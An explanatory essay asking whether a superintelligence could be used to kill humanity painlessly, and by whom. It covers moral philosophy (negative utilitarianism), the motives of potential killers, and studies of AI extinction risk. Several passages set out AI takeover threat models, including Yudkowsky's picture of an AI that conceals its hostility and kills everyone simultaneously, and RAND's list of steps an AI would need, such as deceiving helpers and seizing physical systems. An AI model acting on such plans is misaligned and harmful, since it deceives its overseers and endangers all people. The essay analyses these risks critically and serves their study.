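# Could a superintelligence be misused for painless mass killing, and by whom?

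## The question and the terms it depends on

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Writers on the subject discuss the danger that a person or group could use such a system to kill very large numbers of people, or everyone, without causing them pain. This fear connects two older subjects: the study of who commits mass murder and why, and a debate in moral philosophy about whether certain theories would approve of painlessly ending all human life.

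The dispute depends on two claims. The first is that terrorists, groups bent on genocide, and self-proclaimed executioners, the people usually feared in this context, would be unlikely to kill painlessly on a mass scale even if they could. Self-proclaimed executioners are people who claim the right to end other lives, as a mercy or as a punishment. The second claim is that only a superintelligence could make painless mass killing possible.

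No known author has made the first claim in full, so it is a reconstruction. Its nearest published basis is *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), in which the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued that most terrorists would not deliberately wipe out humanity, because their goals need humanity to go on existing. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by killing everyone. Torres thought the same of most states. But this argument is narrower than the first claim, because it concerns killing everyone rather than killing a great many people, and it does not address pain. It also does not cover someone who would kill out of mercy, since he has no political aim that extinction would frustrate. The full claim needs a second argument, that people who would kill on this scale mostly do not care whether their victims suffer (or want them to), and so have no particular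 use for a painless method.

The second claim also has a partial precedent. *The World Destruction Argument* (Knutsson 2019) cites the view of Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, that artificial general intelligence is the only known technology highly likely to cause complete human extinction. Artificial general intelligence means roughly an AI with at least human ability across a wide range of areas, which is a lower threshold than superintelligence. The second claim also requires that somebody could steer the technology towards a painless extinction, which doesn't follow from its being likely to cause extinction.

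The two claims, one about motive and the other about means, could both be true. But if nobody has ever had the means to kill millions painlessly, the fact that nobody has tried is weak evidence about who would. Torres made a version of this point about people who want to end suffering, saying that some of them might become dangerous only once the means were widely available. If the claim about means is false, the danger could arise before a superintelligence exists.

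### What the words cover

The words "almost every kind of thinking" exclude a program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else. The online *Superintelligence FAQ* defines superintelligence more loosely, as a mind much more intelligent than any human. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of superintelligence. A machine might think as humans do but enormously faster; at a million times human speed, a year of thought takes about 31 seconds. Or it might form concepts that human brains cannot, just as a chipmunk cannot form the concept of a stock market. This distinction matters for the second claim, because "only a superintelligence" could mean that painless mass killing needs a machine's speed or that it needs ideas no human could have. The latter is a much stronger claim, since a machine that was merely fast would reach sooner what human researchers might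 eventually reach themselves.

Misuse is harm that a person or group deliberately causes with an AI, as opposed to harm that the AI causes in pursuit of its own goals. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts imagined catastrophes by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether the intent lay with a state, another institution, individuals, or the AI itself. Misuse covers the first three of these cases. For example, a dictator who orders an AI to destroy a population misuses it. Torres imagines a superintelligence that exterminates humans because it wants to rid the world of human sadness. This would not be misuse, even if the killing were painless, because no human wanted anyone dead. It would be misuse if a programmer had built the machine to get that result. Accidents are not misuse either, although Torres suspects that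 they could prove the greater danger.

Omnicide, in the strict sense, is the deliberate killing of every human being. Critch and Tsimerman use the word more broadly, for events that kill all or almost all humans, and they count a catastrophe as intentional even if the killers meant to cause only some of the deaths. They model this on the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer is also responsible for the deaths of bystanders. If a state set out to destroy a rival's population and the resulting war killed everyone, their definition would count it as intentional omnicide. The strict definition would not, because nobody aimed to kill everyone. The strict definition is the more helpful one for asking who would *want* omnicide.

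Genocide consists of acts meant to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Raphael Lemkin, a Polish Jew who escaped the Holocaust and campaigned for recognition of the crime, coined the word (Dutton et al., 2005). Genocide differs from omnicide in who the killer expects to survive, as well as in scale. A regime that murders a minority expects its own people to live on afterward. Someone who intends omnicide expects nobody to be left to benefit, and normally has to accept his own death as well.

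"Painless" is the hardest term in the question to define. In the narrow sense, a killing is painless if the person killed feels no bodily pain. In the full sense, it is painless only if nobody suffers at all, including through fear beforehand, injury or bereavement. A man who dies in his sleep and leaves a grieving widow dies painlessly only in the narrow sense. The same is true of a prisoner who feels nothing when he is executed but has spent weeks dreading it. The full sense has the awkward consequence that a massacre of half a country could hardly count as painless, because survivors would grieve for the dead, whereas the sudden and unforeseen death of everyone at once could.

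### An objection that assumed the means

The idea of killing everybody painlessly started as an objection to a kind of moral theory, not as a forecast or a threat. Two philosophers raised the objection within three years of each other.

In 1955 the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised an objection to his own views, which Petersson (2009) sets out in *Ingemar Hedenius moralfilosofi*. Hedenius held that right actions are those with the best consequences. He also held that some evils, such as a child being tormented to death, are so bad that no amount of good can outweigh them. Human life contains such evils, so human life as a whole is bad. If one can abolish a bad thing without making the world otherwise worse, one ought to, and on his account a universe without people is neither good nor bad. So anyone who could kill humanity "very quickly" ought to do it, provided that the killing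 caused less suffering than humanity's survival would.

Hedenius thought this about as absurd as a conclusion could be, so he looked for the faulty premise. He kept his pessimism and, in 1955, gave up strict impartiality between times. He argued that people may give past evils less weight than those of their own day. Any verdict on life is then relative to its period, and nobody has the right to make one period's verdict final. Later he stipulated that the rule about abolishing bad things did not apply to life as a whole. According to Petersson, his reason was that we cannot bear to apply the rule consistently.

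The famous version is the English one, from R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism*, a two-page note of 1958. Smart was answering Karl Popper, who had proposed that ethics should demand the least avoidable suffering for all rather than the greatest happiness. Negative utilitarianism makes this the whole of morality, so the only duty is to minimize total suffering. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that would kill all of humanity "instantly and painlessly". Because this would prevent the suffering that everyone alive will otherwise experience before dying naturally, the ruler has a duty under this theory to use the weapon. Smart assumed we would all call this wicked, and concluded that the theory must be wrong. He conceded that Popper had other principles, against tyranny and for tolerance, that might stop the "benevolent world-exploder".

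Smart's word "painlessly" blocks the reply that the killing would itself cause suffering, but he did not strictly need it. Elsewhere in the note he remarks that the theory might also justify somewhat painful killing, since the illness and toothache ahead of most people outweigh a brief agony. He also saw the gap between the narrow and full senses of "painless". When one person dies, he wrote, those who loved him may grieve and his family may lose its breadwinner, but this problem disappears if the whole human race dies.

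Philosophers have repeated the objection ever since. In Knutsson's version, which he calls the elimination argument for short, someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, painlessly, and negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right to do so. Negative utilitarians have replies, many of them practical reasons against ever trying. None of these versions explains how the killer gets the means. Hedenius wrote "someone" and named no method. Smart imagined a ruler who had the weapon, but did not ask how the ruler got it or whether someone who rules a country is likely to want everyone in it dead.

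Smart's example is fair as philosophy, because a case only has to be conceivable, not probable, to test a moral theory. But in a discussion of real dangers, we can't simply assume the weapon he stipulated. A later exchange shows how easily people overlook this. In 1978 the Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström objected to Hedenius that we ought to make the future good instead of abolishing it. In an interview published by Knutsson (2019), Bergström agreed that only many people acting together have this option. He said Hedenius should have answered that he could not make the future good, and that his principles, which Bergström did not share, therefore told him to end humanity. But a lone professor who is too weak to improve the future is also too weak to end humanity, unless we assume he already has the weapon.

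### Agents and tools

In *Agential Risks*, Torres separates agents, which can decide for themselves what to do, from tools, the technologies that agents might put to work for their own purposes. A tool endangers nobody until an agent uses it. Torres complained that scholars of human extinction had written at length about dangerous technologies while lumping the people who might use them together as "terrorists" or "psychopaths".

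*Who would destroy the world?* compares two imagined worlds. World A is full of weapons that could destroy it, and virtually every citizen has access to them. World B has one such weapon, which a quarter of the population can access. Someone who considers only the weapons would choose to live in B. But if A's citizens are pacifists and B's are psychopaths, most people would choose A instead, even though the weapons in each world haven't changed.

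The example shows that one cannot judge the danger from the technology alone. It is less informative about the actual world, because everyone in each imaginary population is of the same kind. Where a single user could kill everyone, the danger depends on the worst person with access, and the average citizen's character hardly matters. World A stays safe only as long as it has practically no exceptions. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expressed a similar worry in January 2026. In the passages that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reproduced, he describes most individual bad actors as disturbed and unpredictable, and suggests that the unskilled among them might gain most from AI that makes killing easier. On this view, lack of skill has until now kept many willing people away from the worst tools.

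Superintelligence also strains the distinction between agents and tools. Torres classes it as an agent, reasoning that an AI of human level or above makes its own decisions. If so, a would-be killer who turns to a superintelligence is giving an order to something that may disagree with it, rather than using a weapon.

### Four conditions

*Who shapes global risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the question of what happens if an actor has both the capability and the motivation to cause a catastrophe. For painless mass killing, this combination consists of four conditions, all of which must hold at once for the threat to exist.

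1. Someone wants the killing.
2. Painlessness matters to that person.
3. The person can obtain the capability.
4. Nothing stops the attempt.

Discussions tend to skip the second condition, that the killer wants the deaths to be painless, which separates this threat from mass murder in general. A killer who does not mind his victims' pain has no reason to insist on a painless method. He may well be dangerous with a superintelligence, perhaps more so, but he poses a different threat. In a fictional scenario by Critch and Tsimerman, small groups plot omnicide for four motives: punishing humanity for its crimes, clearing the way for AI, ending human unhappiness, and enjoying the ultimate power over others. Only the wish to end unhappiness gives the killer a reason of his own to care how the deaths feel. Torres expects such motives to shape the choice of weapon, so that a negative utilitarian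 would prefer one likely to kill everyone over one that left more people suffering. Painlessness could also matter indirectly, if it eased the scruples of helpers who would refuse to take part in anything visibly cruel.

The conditions also affect one another. The third is much harder to meet for a person who insists on painlessness in the full sense than for one who doesn't, because he needs a capability that works on everyone, at once and without warning. The number of people who meet the first condition may change once the third becomes realistic, because people could then act on what had been idle opinions about the value of human life. The obstacles relevant to the fourth condition include police, rival states, the companies that control access to AI, and possibly the superintelligence, if it can refuse.

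## What painless mass killing would require, and whether only a superintelligence could do it

To be painless in the full sense, a mass killing would have to meet five requirements at once. The victims must feel no pain, nobody may learn of the killing beforehand, nobody may survive it injured, and nobody may be left to grieve. The attempt must also succeed, because a plot that the police uncover frightens people, and one that only partly works is an ordinary massacre. The narrow sense requires only that the victims feel no pain.

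Philosophers can simply stipulate these conditions. Knutsson collects five thought experiments about killing everyone. Three specify that the killing is painless, and only one of these, which he credits to David Pearce, specifies that it is also instant. In Pearce's case, someone can kill everybody in a world that has become a paradise except for some remaining suffering, which may be mild and brief. This is the most demanding of the five cases, because negative utilitarianism approves of the killing only if it causes less suffering than it prevents. In a near-paradise little suffering is left to prevent, so even a minute of panic could cause more than the killing prevents.

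### Why it would have to be everyone, at once

Killing only part of a population leaves mourners behind. For a rough estimate of how many, suppose that a killer chooses victims at random from eight billion people, each of whom would mourn ten others. If a share *f* of humanity dies, the share left alive and bereaved is (1 − *f*) × (1 − (1 − *f*)^10), which is zero only if nobody dies or everybody does. When one percent die, or 80 million people, about 760 million survivors have lost somebody close to them. When half die, practically all of the remaining four billion have. When 99 percent die, the 80 million survivors have lost nearly everyone they loved.

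Real massacres aren't random. Genocide kills whole families and villages, so fewer of the victims' closest relatives outlive them than the formula implies. But the formula also leaves out the survivors' fear that they will be next. A community with no contact with the outside world would come closest to being an exception, but no such community has millions of members. A hypothetical technology could also spare the survivors their grief, though anybody who had it could presumably relieve much suffering without killing people.

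Even if everyone were killed, the deaths would have to come so close together that nobody had time to notice anyone else's. If they were spread over days, people who died later would hear about the earlier deaths. A gap of just one minute would let a mother watch her child collapse, and at any hour billions of people are awake and in company.

The method would also have to almost never fail, which is extremely hard with so many people. If each person has a small chance *p* of surviving injured or of feeling what is happening, the expected number of failures is eight billion times *p*. A method that worked on all but one person in a million would fail about 8,000 people. To bring the expected number down to one, *p* would have to be one in eight billion, and for a 99 percent chance of no failures it would have to be about a hundred times smaller. The 99 percent figure assumes that failures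 are independent, which they probably wouldn't be, because whatever saved one person might well save the neighbors too. For the same expected number of failures, such clustering makes a perfect result somewhat more likely, but it also means that any failure would tend to involve more people.

The discussion above covers only human suffering. If "nobody suffers" includes animals, the condition would not be met even if every human died at the same moment, because billions of farm animals would be shut in with no one to feed or water them.

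### Whether killing everyone needs a superintelligence

Only the death of everyone could pass the test, so it matters whether anything short of a superintelligence could cause it. Knutsson concluded that nuclear war would seemingly not cause human extinction, and neither would the special bombs that people sometimes call doomsday machines. Disease seemed to him more feasible but still extremely difficult. He also considered "grey goo", self-replicating machines that consume living things, and cited the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which judged them extremely difficult to design and build. He counted AI among the most feasible routes to extinction.

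This review is one paragraph in a moral philosophy paper, and it relies on other people's work, some of it from the early 1980s. Knutsson used it only to cast doubt on the common view that killing everyone is more realistic than killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings. He argued that an AI able to do the killing might also create vast numbers of new sentient beings, whose suffering could exceed whatever the killing had prevented. So the review is better evidence that extinction is hard than that AI is the only way to cause it.

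Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described a more systematic study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to refute their hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change, and also concluded that it would be very hard for an AI to kill everyone, though they could not rule it out. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if the AI launched every warhead in the world. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

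The team also identified four things an AI would need to do. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep working without human support, because full extinction would take further action after society had begun to collapse. Such an extinction would be far from painless, since the last people to die would have lived through everyone else's deaths. The team assessed only whether an AI could succeed, so it had no reason to count this suffering as a failure, but a killer who cared about suffering would.

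Some people in online forums on catastrophic risk hold the opposite view, that extinction needs no superintelligence. They say that somebody with enough resources could wipe out humanity today or in the near future, or that fairly simple AI would be enough to close whatever gap remains. Others in the same discussions answer that a very high death toll is much easier to reach than extinction, because governments would detect what was happening and respond. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about the last small fraction of humanity. The RAND study by Vermeer's team supports the second group, since it found that extinction would be very hard to cause, but it did not claim that extinction would be impossible without a superintelligence.

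Luckily, the forum view could be right about extinction and still leave the claim about painless killing untouched. There are two claims here that people tend to run together:

- Killing everyone requires a superintelligence.
- Killing everyone painlessly requires a superintelligence.

If killing everyone requires a superintelligence, then so does killing everyone painlessly, because the painless version is a special case. But painless killing could require a superintelligence even if extinction doesn't, since somebody might exterminate humanity over several terrible years with ordinary technology and still have no way to do it in an instant. None of the routes that Knutsson and Vermeer considered includes an explanation of how it could be instant and painless for everybody, and neither does the forum argument. To that extent, the claim that painless killing requires a superintelligence is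 stronger than the claim that extinction does.

The claim that only a superintelligence could do this is still hard to prove, because it covers every other technology that people might ever develop. Failing to find an alternative so far doesn't establish it. If speed were the superintelligence's only advantage, many copies of a lesser AI might also succeed. But nobody has publicly described a credible way to meet the five requirements with existing technology.

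In the narrow sense, the claim is weaker still, because it allows for fear, grief and survivors. States already try to kill individual people without bodily pain, and none has needed a superintelligence to try. Their results are the best evidence of how reliably people can do this.

### What institutions that promised humane killing achieved

American executions are better evidence on this than killings by regimes that called murder a mercy, as the Nazis did, because those regimes had good reason to lie about how their victims died. American executions are more or less public, and the authorities have repeatedly changed the method with the stated aim of making death less cruel.

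*Gruesome Spectacles* (2014), by Sarat and Blumstein, traces these changes from 1890 to 2010. Austin Sarat, who teaches jurisprudence and political science at Amherst College, counted 8,776 executions in the period and classed 276 of them, or 3.15 percent, as botched. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Botched Executions*, which reproduces his figures, he counts an execution as botched if it broke down or departed from its protocol, which can mean the official guidelines or the norms and advertised virtues of the method. The definition includes problems and delays that "at least arguably" caused unnecessary agony, and gross incompetence by the executioner. Lethal injection had the highest rate of any method in the sample, at about 7 percent. Each new technology was supposed to improve on the one before, but Sarat writes that the promises of safety, reliability and humaneness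 "have not generally been fulfilled".

The definition is very broad, and Conklin (2022), a professor of business law, attacks it sharply in *Botched Statistics on Botched Executions*. Sarat's 75 botched lethal injections include one in which the prisoner resisted the guards taking him from his cell and another in which an official opened a curtain too early. By Conklin's count, 64 of the 75 show no sign of a painful death beyond the discomfort of a needle, and the other eleven contain only some indication that one could read as pain. Conklin also found that Sarat had left out a plainly botched execution from 1951.

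Conklin's criticism seems right to me as far as painlessness goes, or at least I don't see how an early curtain hurts anybody. But the promise still isn't met, because eleven cases among the 1,054 lethal injections in the sample is about one percent. Neither figure measures what the prisoners felt, because they are dead and can't report it. Conditions were also unusually favorable, since prisoners were killed one at a time, in a building made for the purpose, by staff who had been able to prepare. Applied to eight billion people, a failure rate of one percent is 80 million, and Sarat's 3.15 percent is about 250 million. These aren't forecasts, because no one would carry out an omnicide as a series of executions, but they show roughly how far institutions have been from the one in eight billion that the full sense of "painless" would need.

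Veterinarians have more experience of killing in large numbers, and they distinguish it from putting a sick pet to sleep. The American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA) has separate guidelines for euthanasia, humane slaughter and depopulation, as AVMA's *Humane endings* sets out. Depopulation means the rapid destruction of many animals in response to an emergency, such as a disease outbreak or a natural disaster. AVMA's *Member comment sought on draft guidelines for depopulation* (2017) describes the draft as the association's first detailed guidance on the subject, and notes that it applies only after someone has decided to depopulate.

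The guidelines aim to give as much consideration to animal welfare "as practicable within the constraints" of the emergency, and the AVMA warns that the need for a rapid response may severely limit the available options. So even a profession strongly committed to humane killing promises only to do what circumstances allow when it must kill many animals quickly, although the animals can't understand what is about to happen or organize against it. The comparison has limits, because the veterinarians' difficulty comes partly from haste, and a patient killer might have years to prepare. But veterinarians don't have to hide from the animals, and they have the law on their side.

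The two records show that good intentions, official backing and a century of trying have not made killing reliably painless even on a small scale, which is reason to be suspicious of anyone who assumes it could be done on a large one. But neither record shows that painless mass killing in the narrow sense is impossible without a superintelligence.

### Whether a superintelligence would be enough

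Even if only a superintelligence could kill everyone painlessly, it might not be able to. The best-known picture of everyone dying at once comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued for many years that advanced AI will probably kill humanity. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that losing a conflict with a sufficiently powerful intelligence looks at least as deadly as a world in which everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". He means this as a lower bound, because he thinks a mind much better than his own would find something at least as effective as the best plan he can think of.

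The AI would kill everyone at once for strategic reasons, not out of mercy. In a written discussion of the same idea, Yudkowsky explained that simultaneous death minimizes the tiny chance that some human response would disrupt the plan. The AI would conceal its hostility while it raised its probability of success from 90 percent to 99 and then to 99.9999, and would act once the drawbacks of waiting outweighed the benefits. This would incidentally meet most of the requirements for a painless killing, since there would be no warning and nobody left to grieve. Yudkowsky doesn't address whether the last second would hurt, and an AI whose only goal was to win would have no reason to care.

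Yudkowsky is also describing a machine with its own goals, so the scenario isn't misuse. It is still relevant because a machine able to kill this way for its own ends would also be able to do it on a person's orders. But that person would need the machine to follow the instruction to kill painlessly, and *AGI Ruin* largely argues that developers are not on course to make such a system follow much simpler instructions. Yudkowsky says he would gladly accept a powerful AI that carried out one enormous engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Ensuring that a mass killing was painless would require much more precise control than that.

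To explain why intelligence should be so powerful, *AGI Ruin* starts with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Yudkowsky concludes that neither human ability nor human learning speed sets a ceiling for AI. He grants that learning has theoretical limits. One bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can rule out at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. But that limit still allows fast learning, since 33 such answers are enough to single out one possibility among eight billion.

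Sceptics object to extrapolating from games to the physical world. The complete rules of Go fit on a page, so a program can generate unlimited perfect experience of the game. The physical world has no such rulebook, and Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that simulating it accurately takes a lot of real-world data. An earlier piece in the same newsletter complained that people who expect a sudden leap in technology drew the wrong lesson from computer chess.

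Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Physicists know the laws that govern ordinary atoms and molecules, but exact calculations from those laws soon outgrow any computer. Describing *N* electrons on a grid with *K* points in each of the three directions of space requires storing roughly *K*^(3*N*) numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. With ten points in each direction, describing them would take 10^84 numbers, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Greater intelligence wouldn't reduce that requirement, so scientists use approximations instead, often very successfully. A superintelligence would presumably find better ones, but it would still have to find out where they go wrong, which would normally require experiments.

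*Contra EY*, a reply that appeared about a week after *AGI Ruin*, asks in its subtitle whether an AI could destroy us without trial and error. It notes that Yudkowsky gives no explicit timeline, although he implies that the destruction would be too quick to stop, and that he doesn't find the question of how it would happen especially interesting. Whether the AI would need trial and error matters more for painless killing than for killing in general. An AI that only wanted to win could tolerate a messy first attempt and try again with the survivors. A painless killing allows no second attempt and no realistic rehearsal, because a trial on human beings would leave mourners and might give the plan away.

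Yudkowsky makes the same argument about the people trying to control AI. He thinks most of the danger comes from their having to succeed on the first critical try, when science ordinarily proceeds through many failures. If that handicaps the engineers so much, it presumably handicaps the machine to some degree. He would answer that a superintelligence needs far fewer tries than we do. That may be true, but nobody knows how many fewer.

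The fullest list of what might hold intelligence back comes from a believer in its power. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he expects it to run into five kinds of limit:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells, animals and hardware take the time they take, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
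- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence might not help them much.
- Some systems are chaotic, so that even an enormously capable AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can.
- People get in the way, through laws, habits and institutions.
- Physical laws are absolute.

Amodei was writing about curing diseases, so his limits apply somewhat differently to killing. Part of the fourth limit would disappear, because an AI that obeyed a murderer would not respect the law or the rules of clinical trials. The rest of it would be stronger, since people who would merely be slow to adopt a new medicine would actively resist their own deaths if they found out. The limit on prediction seems to me the most serious. A scheme that must work on everyone at the same moment depends on the condition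 and circumstances of eight billion people, which an AI can't deduce from first principles, however intelligent it is.

None of these limits is guaranteed to hold. Amodei expects intelligence to overcome most of them over time, leaving only things like physical law fixed. A critic discussing *Machines of Loving Grace* on the forum LessWrong thought he had still made too much of them, and asked how anybody could be confident that there are no ways at all to speed up or circumvent the bottlenecks. That seems a fair question about bottlenecks in general, since the sceptic has to predict what a much better mind won't think of. But Yudkowsky's side can't treat the failure to rule out a capability as evidence that it exists, and painless omnicide would require a very nearly perfect capability.

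Some people who take AI catastrophe seriously don't expect everyone to die at once. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* supposes that AIs have seized practically all power, and guesses that there would then be about a 25 percent chance of human extinction, meaning that everyone dies within 300 years of the takeover. In the other 75 percent of cases, around 35 percent of people would die, which brings the expected share of deaths to roughly half of humanity. Many of these deaths would be a by-product of industrial expansion by AIs that weren't motivated enough to keep people alive. These are guesses from self-described low-effort notes, but they show that someone can believe in an all-powerful AI and enormous numbers of deaths without believing that those deaths would be painless.

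Another objection is that an AI which killed everyone at once would probably kill itself too. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* (TAI means "transformative AI") points out that data centers depend on power stations that people run, and on chips that wear out in about five to seven years. Replacing the chips requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, and much of the knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. An AI could try to learn all of this beforehand, but it would have to test itself, and people would notice it practicing semiconductor manufacturing much more easily than they would notice it lying. One reader complained that the post overstates the obstacles because it never seriously tries to solve them from the AI's point of view.

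This objection gives little reason to dismiss the risk of misuse, even if it succeeds against Yudkowsky. It works only if the AI has long-term goals that it must survive to pursue, and AI Impacts concedes that murder-suicide happens among humans and could happen in this case. Someone who wanted to end all human life, and had an AI that would obey him, would not need the power stations to keep running afterwards.

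## People who would kill to end suffering

Among people who might want to kill on a huge scale, those who want to end suffering have the clearest reason to insist that the killing be painless. They are hard to count, partly because outsiders group together several views that recommend different things.

One relevant view is negative utilitarianism, the target of Smart's 1958 objection. Another is antinatalism, the belief that it is wrong to have children because every child will suffer. Its best-known defender is the South African philosopher David Benatar. Mogensen quotes him in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* as writing that it would be "better, all things considered, if there were no more people". But Benatar wants humanity to die out by not having children. He objects to extinction by killing because it cuts short lives that have already begun.

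Efilists (from "life" spelled backwards) want all sentient life to end. According to Pozzoli (2025), in *Murder of the Universe?*, efilism appeared in the late 2000s and has stayed almost entirely online, where most believers gather around a few influencers. Promortalists believe that it is better to be dead than alive, and researchers disagree about whether they mean this for other people too. Pozzoli writes that promortalists accept or even encourage suicide but oppose harming others, which would make them mainly a danger to themselves and to people they influence. Baumgartner (2025), in *Killing for Nothing*, writes that promortalists want death to come sooner whether or not the person chooses it. If so, some of them could be the self-proclaimed executioners that people fear. Each account may be right about some promortalists, since these are small online communities with no agreed creed.

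Holding one of these views is very different from wanting to kill for it. Knutsson (2022) asks what a person may do who thinks that human extinction would be less bad than humanity's survival. His examples include publishing a book, advising on risky biotechnology, and arguing that governments should spend less on colonizing space and more on preventing violence. He excludes killing from the discussion, and he stresses that thinking extinction less bad is different from longing for it. But he also mentions a website written by people who want activists to infiltrate and sabotage programs for deflecting asteroids. An asteroid strike would not be painless, so some people who want to end suffering apparently don't insist on a painless end.

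### Why a negative utilitarian might refuse

In Smart's example, the ruler only had to compare a painless death for everyone with the suffering ahead of them. A real person would have much more to consider, and several writers who give priority to reducing suffering have argued that their own principles count against trying to kill everyone.

*The harm of death* (Vinding, 2015) gives the most ordinary reasons not to kill people to end their suffering. Dying often hurts a great deal, and murder rarely makes it hurt less. A failed attempt can leave the victim disabled and cause more suffering than a long and very bad life would have contained. The dead also leave friends and family behind, and can no longer help anyone. These are good reasons against ordinary murder, but they mostly don't apply to a killing that is painless, can't fail and leaves nobody behind.

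Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, bases his argument on cooperation instead. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that space colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevented. But he also thinks that people who keep developing the technology will end up with most of the world's power, so anyone who fights them has only a tiny chance of winning. He would rather let them colonize space in exchange for safeguards against suffering, because he prefers a good chance of getting part of what he wants to a tiny chance of getting all of it.

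Tomasik supports this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does. When the same players meet repeatedly, a betrayed player can retaliate. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated game, and the strategies that did best were never the first to betray. Tomasik also fears that the violence of a few could make "suffering reducers" as hated as eugenics, which is more of a taboo because of the Nazis' crimes. Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) also has a chapter on cooperation.

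Animals are another reason not to kill humanity. If only humans died, Knutsson notes, wild animals would have more room, and nobody would be left who might one day help them. Many species have large numbers of young, most of which die early, so a person who counts animal suffering could conclude that killing humanity would increase the total. Vinding (2015), in *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering*, argues that humanity has to engage with the world to minimize suffering rather than opt out. Killing every sentient being on Earth would leave no animals behind, but creatures that suffer could evolve again. Knutsson mentions a partial answer, which is that a new civilization might not have time to develop before Earth becomes uninhabitable, though simple animals would presumably need much less time.

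Then there is the rest of the universe. If humans die out, aliens might colonize the same region of space and treat its inhabitants worse. Tomasik works through an example with invented numbers:

- Humane colonization from Earth causes 0.5 units of suffering, and alien colonization causes 1 unit.
- There is an even chance that something ruthless, such as a rogue AI, takes over the colonization from Earth and makes it as bad as the aliens' version.
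- The expected suffering if humanity survives is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units.
- If humanity dies out, the expected suffering is 1 × *P*, where *P* is the probability that aliens come instead.

Survival leads to less suffering only if *P* is above 75 percent, and Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident. On these numbers, extinction would lead to less suffering, but he still recommends peace because his case for cooperation doesn't depend on the result of this calculation.

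The reason most relevant to a superintelligence is Knutsson's warning that it might create more suffering than it removed. Even an AI whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible might cause suffering after killing everyone. Tomasik expects such a machine to do science, perhaps with experiments on sentient creatures, and to run factories and mines with huge numbers of intelligent robots that might be able to suffer. Knutsson concludes that this risk makes it unlikely that using AI to kill everyone would ever be a negative utilitarian's best choice.

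He also describes a stranger argument. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many agents who think much as the killer does and face similar choices, so the killer's decision is evidence about theirs. If he decides to override what everyone else on his planet wants, he should expect more of those agents to override things he wants. This argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, which judges a decision by what it is evidence for as well as by what it causes.

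Utilitarians often reply that decent people should train themselves never to consider such acts. Knutsson is less impressed by this reply. The training wouldn't make the act wrong according to the theory. And the best training for a president or a dictator might allow exceptions when the stakes were high enough, which is worrying because they are the most likely to have the means.

### If the machine never failed

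Several of these reasons against killing everyone would disappear if a superintelligence did exactly what its user asked and never made a mistake. It would not fill space with new sufferers, and it could look after the animals or kill them too. It could also stay behind to prevent suffering from evolving again, and deal with the aliens. Knutsson concedes that having an AI kill everyone could become the best choice by negative utilitarian standards if someone were confident enough that it would act on certain values.

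The case for cooperation would also lose most of its force. Axelrod's result depends on the players meeting again, because a player who knows that this is the last round has no revenge to fear. If everyone were killed, nobody would be left to take revenge or to hate suffering reducers. The need for other people's trust would restrain someone who was still trying to get control of a superintelligence, but it would restrain him very little once he had it.

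The argument about similar agents elsewhere would still hold for anyone who accepts it, because it doesn't require survivors on Earth. Doubt about negative utilitarianism would also still apply, because even a flawless machine could do something terrible by carrying out its user's mistaken moral theory.

The user would also have to *know* that the machine was reliable. Suppose the killing prevents one unit of suffering if all goes well, and a malfunction, which has probability *q*, creates *R* units. The killing then reduces expected suffering only if (1 − *q*) is greater than *qR*, so *q* must be below 1/(1 + *R*). If a malfunction would create a million times as much suffering as the killing prevents, the user must be about 99.9999 percent sure that the machine will work. Unfortunately, that reassuringly high figure depends on counting only the suffering on Earth. If the killing would also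 prevent humans from spreading suffering through space, as Tomasik fears they might, *R* could be as low as 1, and the user would only have to think the machine more likely to work than to malfunction.

A more promising objection is that a machine with enough knowledge of eight billion people to kill them all painlessly could probably relieve their suffering instead. David Pearce, who devised the case of the near-paradise, has argued since the 1990s that biotechnology could eventually abolish suffering. A world full of people who never suffer contains no more suffering than an empty one, so negative utilitarianism gives no reason to prefer the empty world, and almost every other moral view counts strongly against it.

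A pessimist can reply that stopping something is easier than making it work well. For example, an anesthetist can end the pain of a disease that no doctor can cure. Relief also has to last, and living people can always suffer again. They might also refuse a treatment that removed grief or hardship they valued. The strict theory would favor painless killing even if the only suffering left were one headache.

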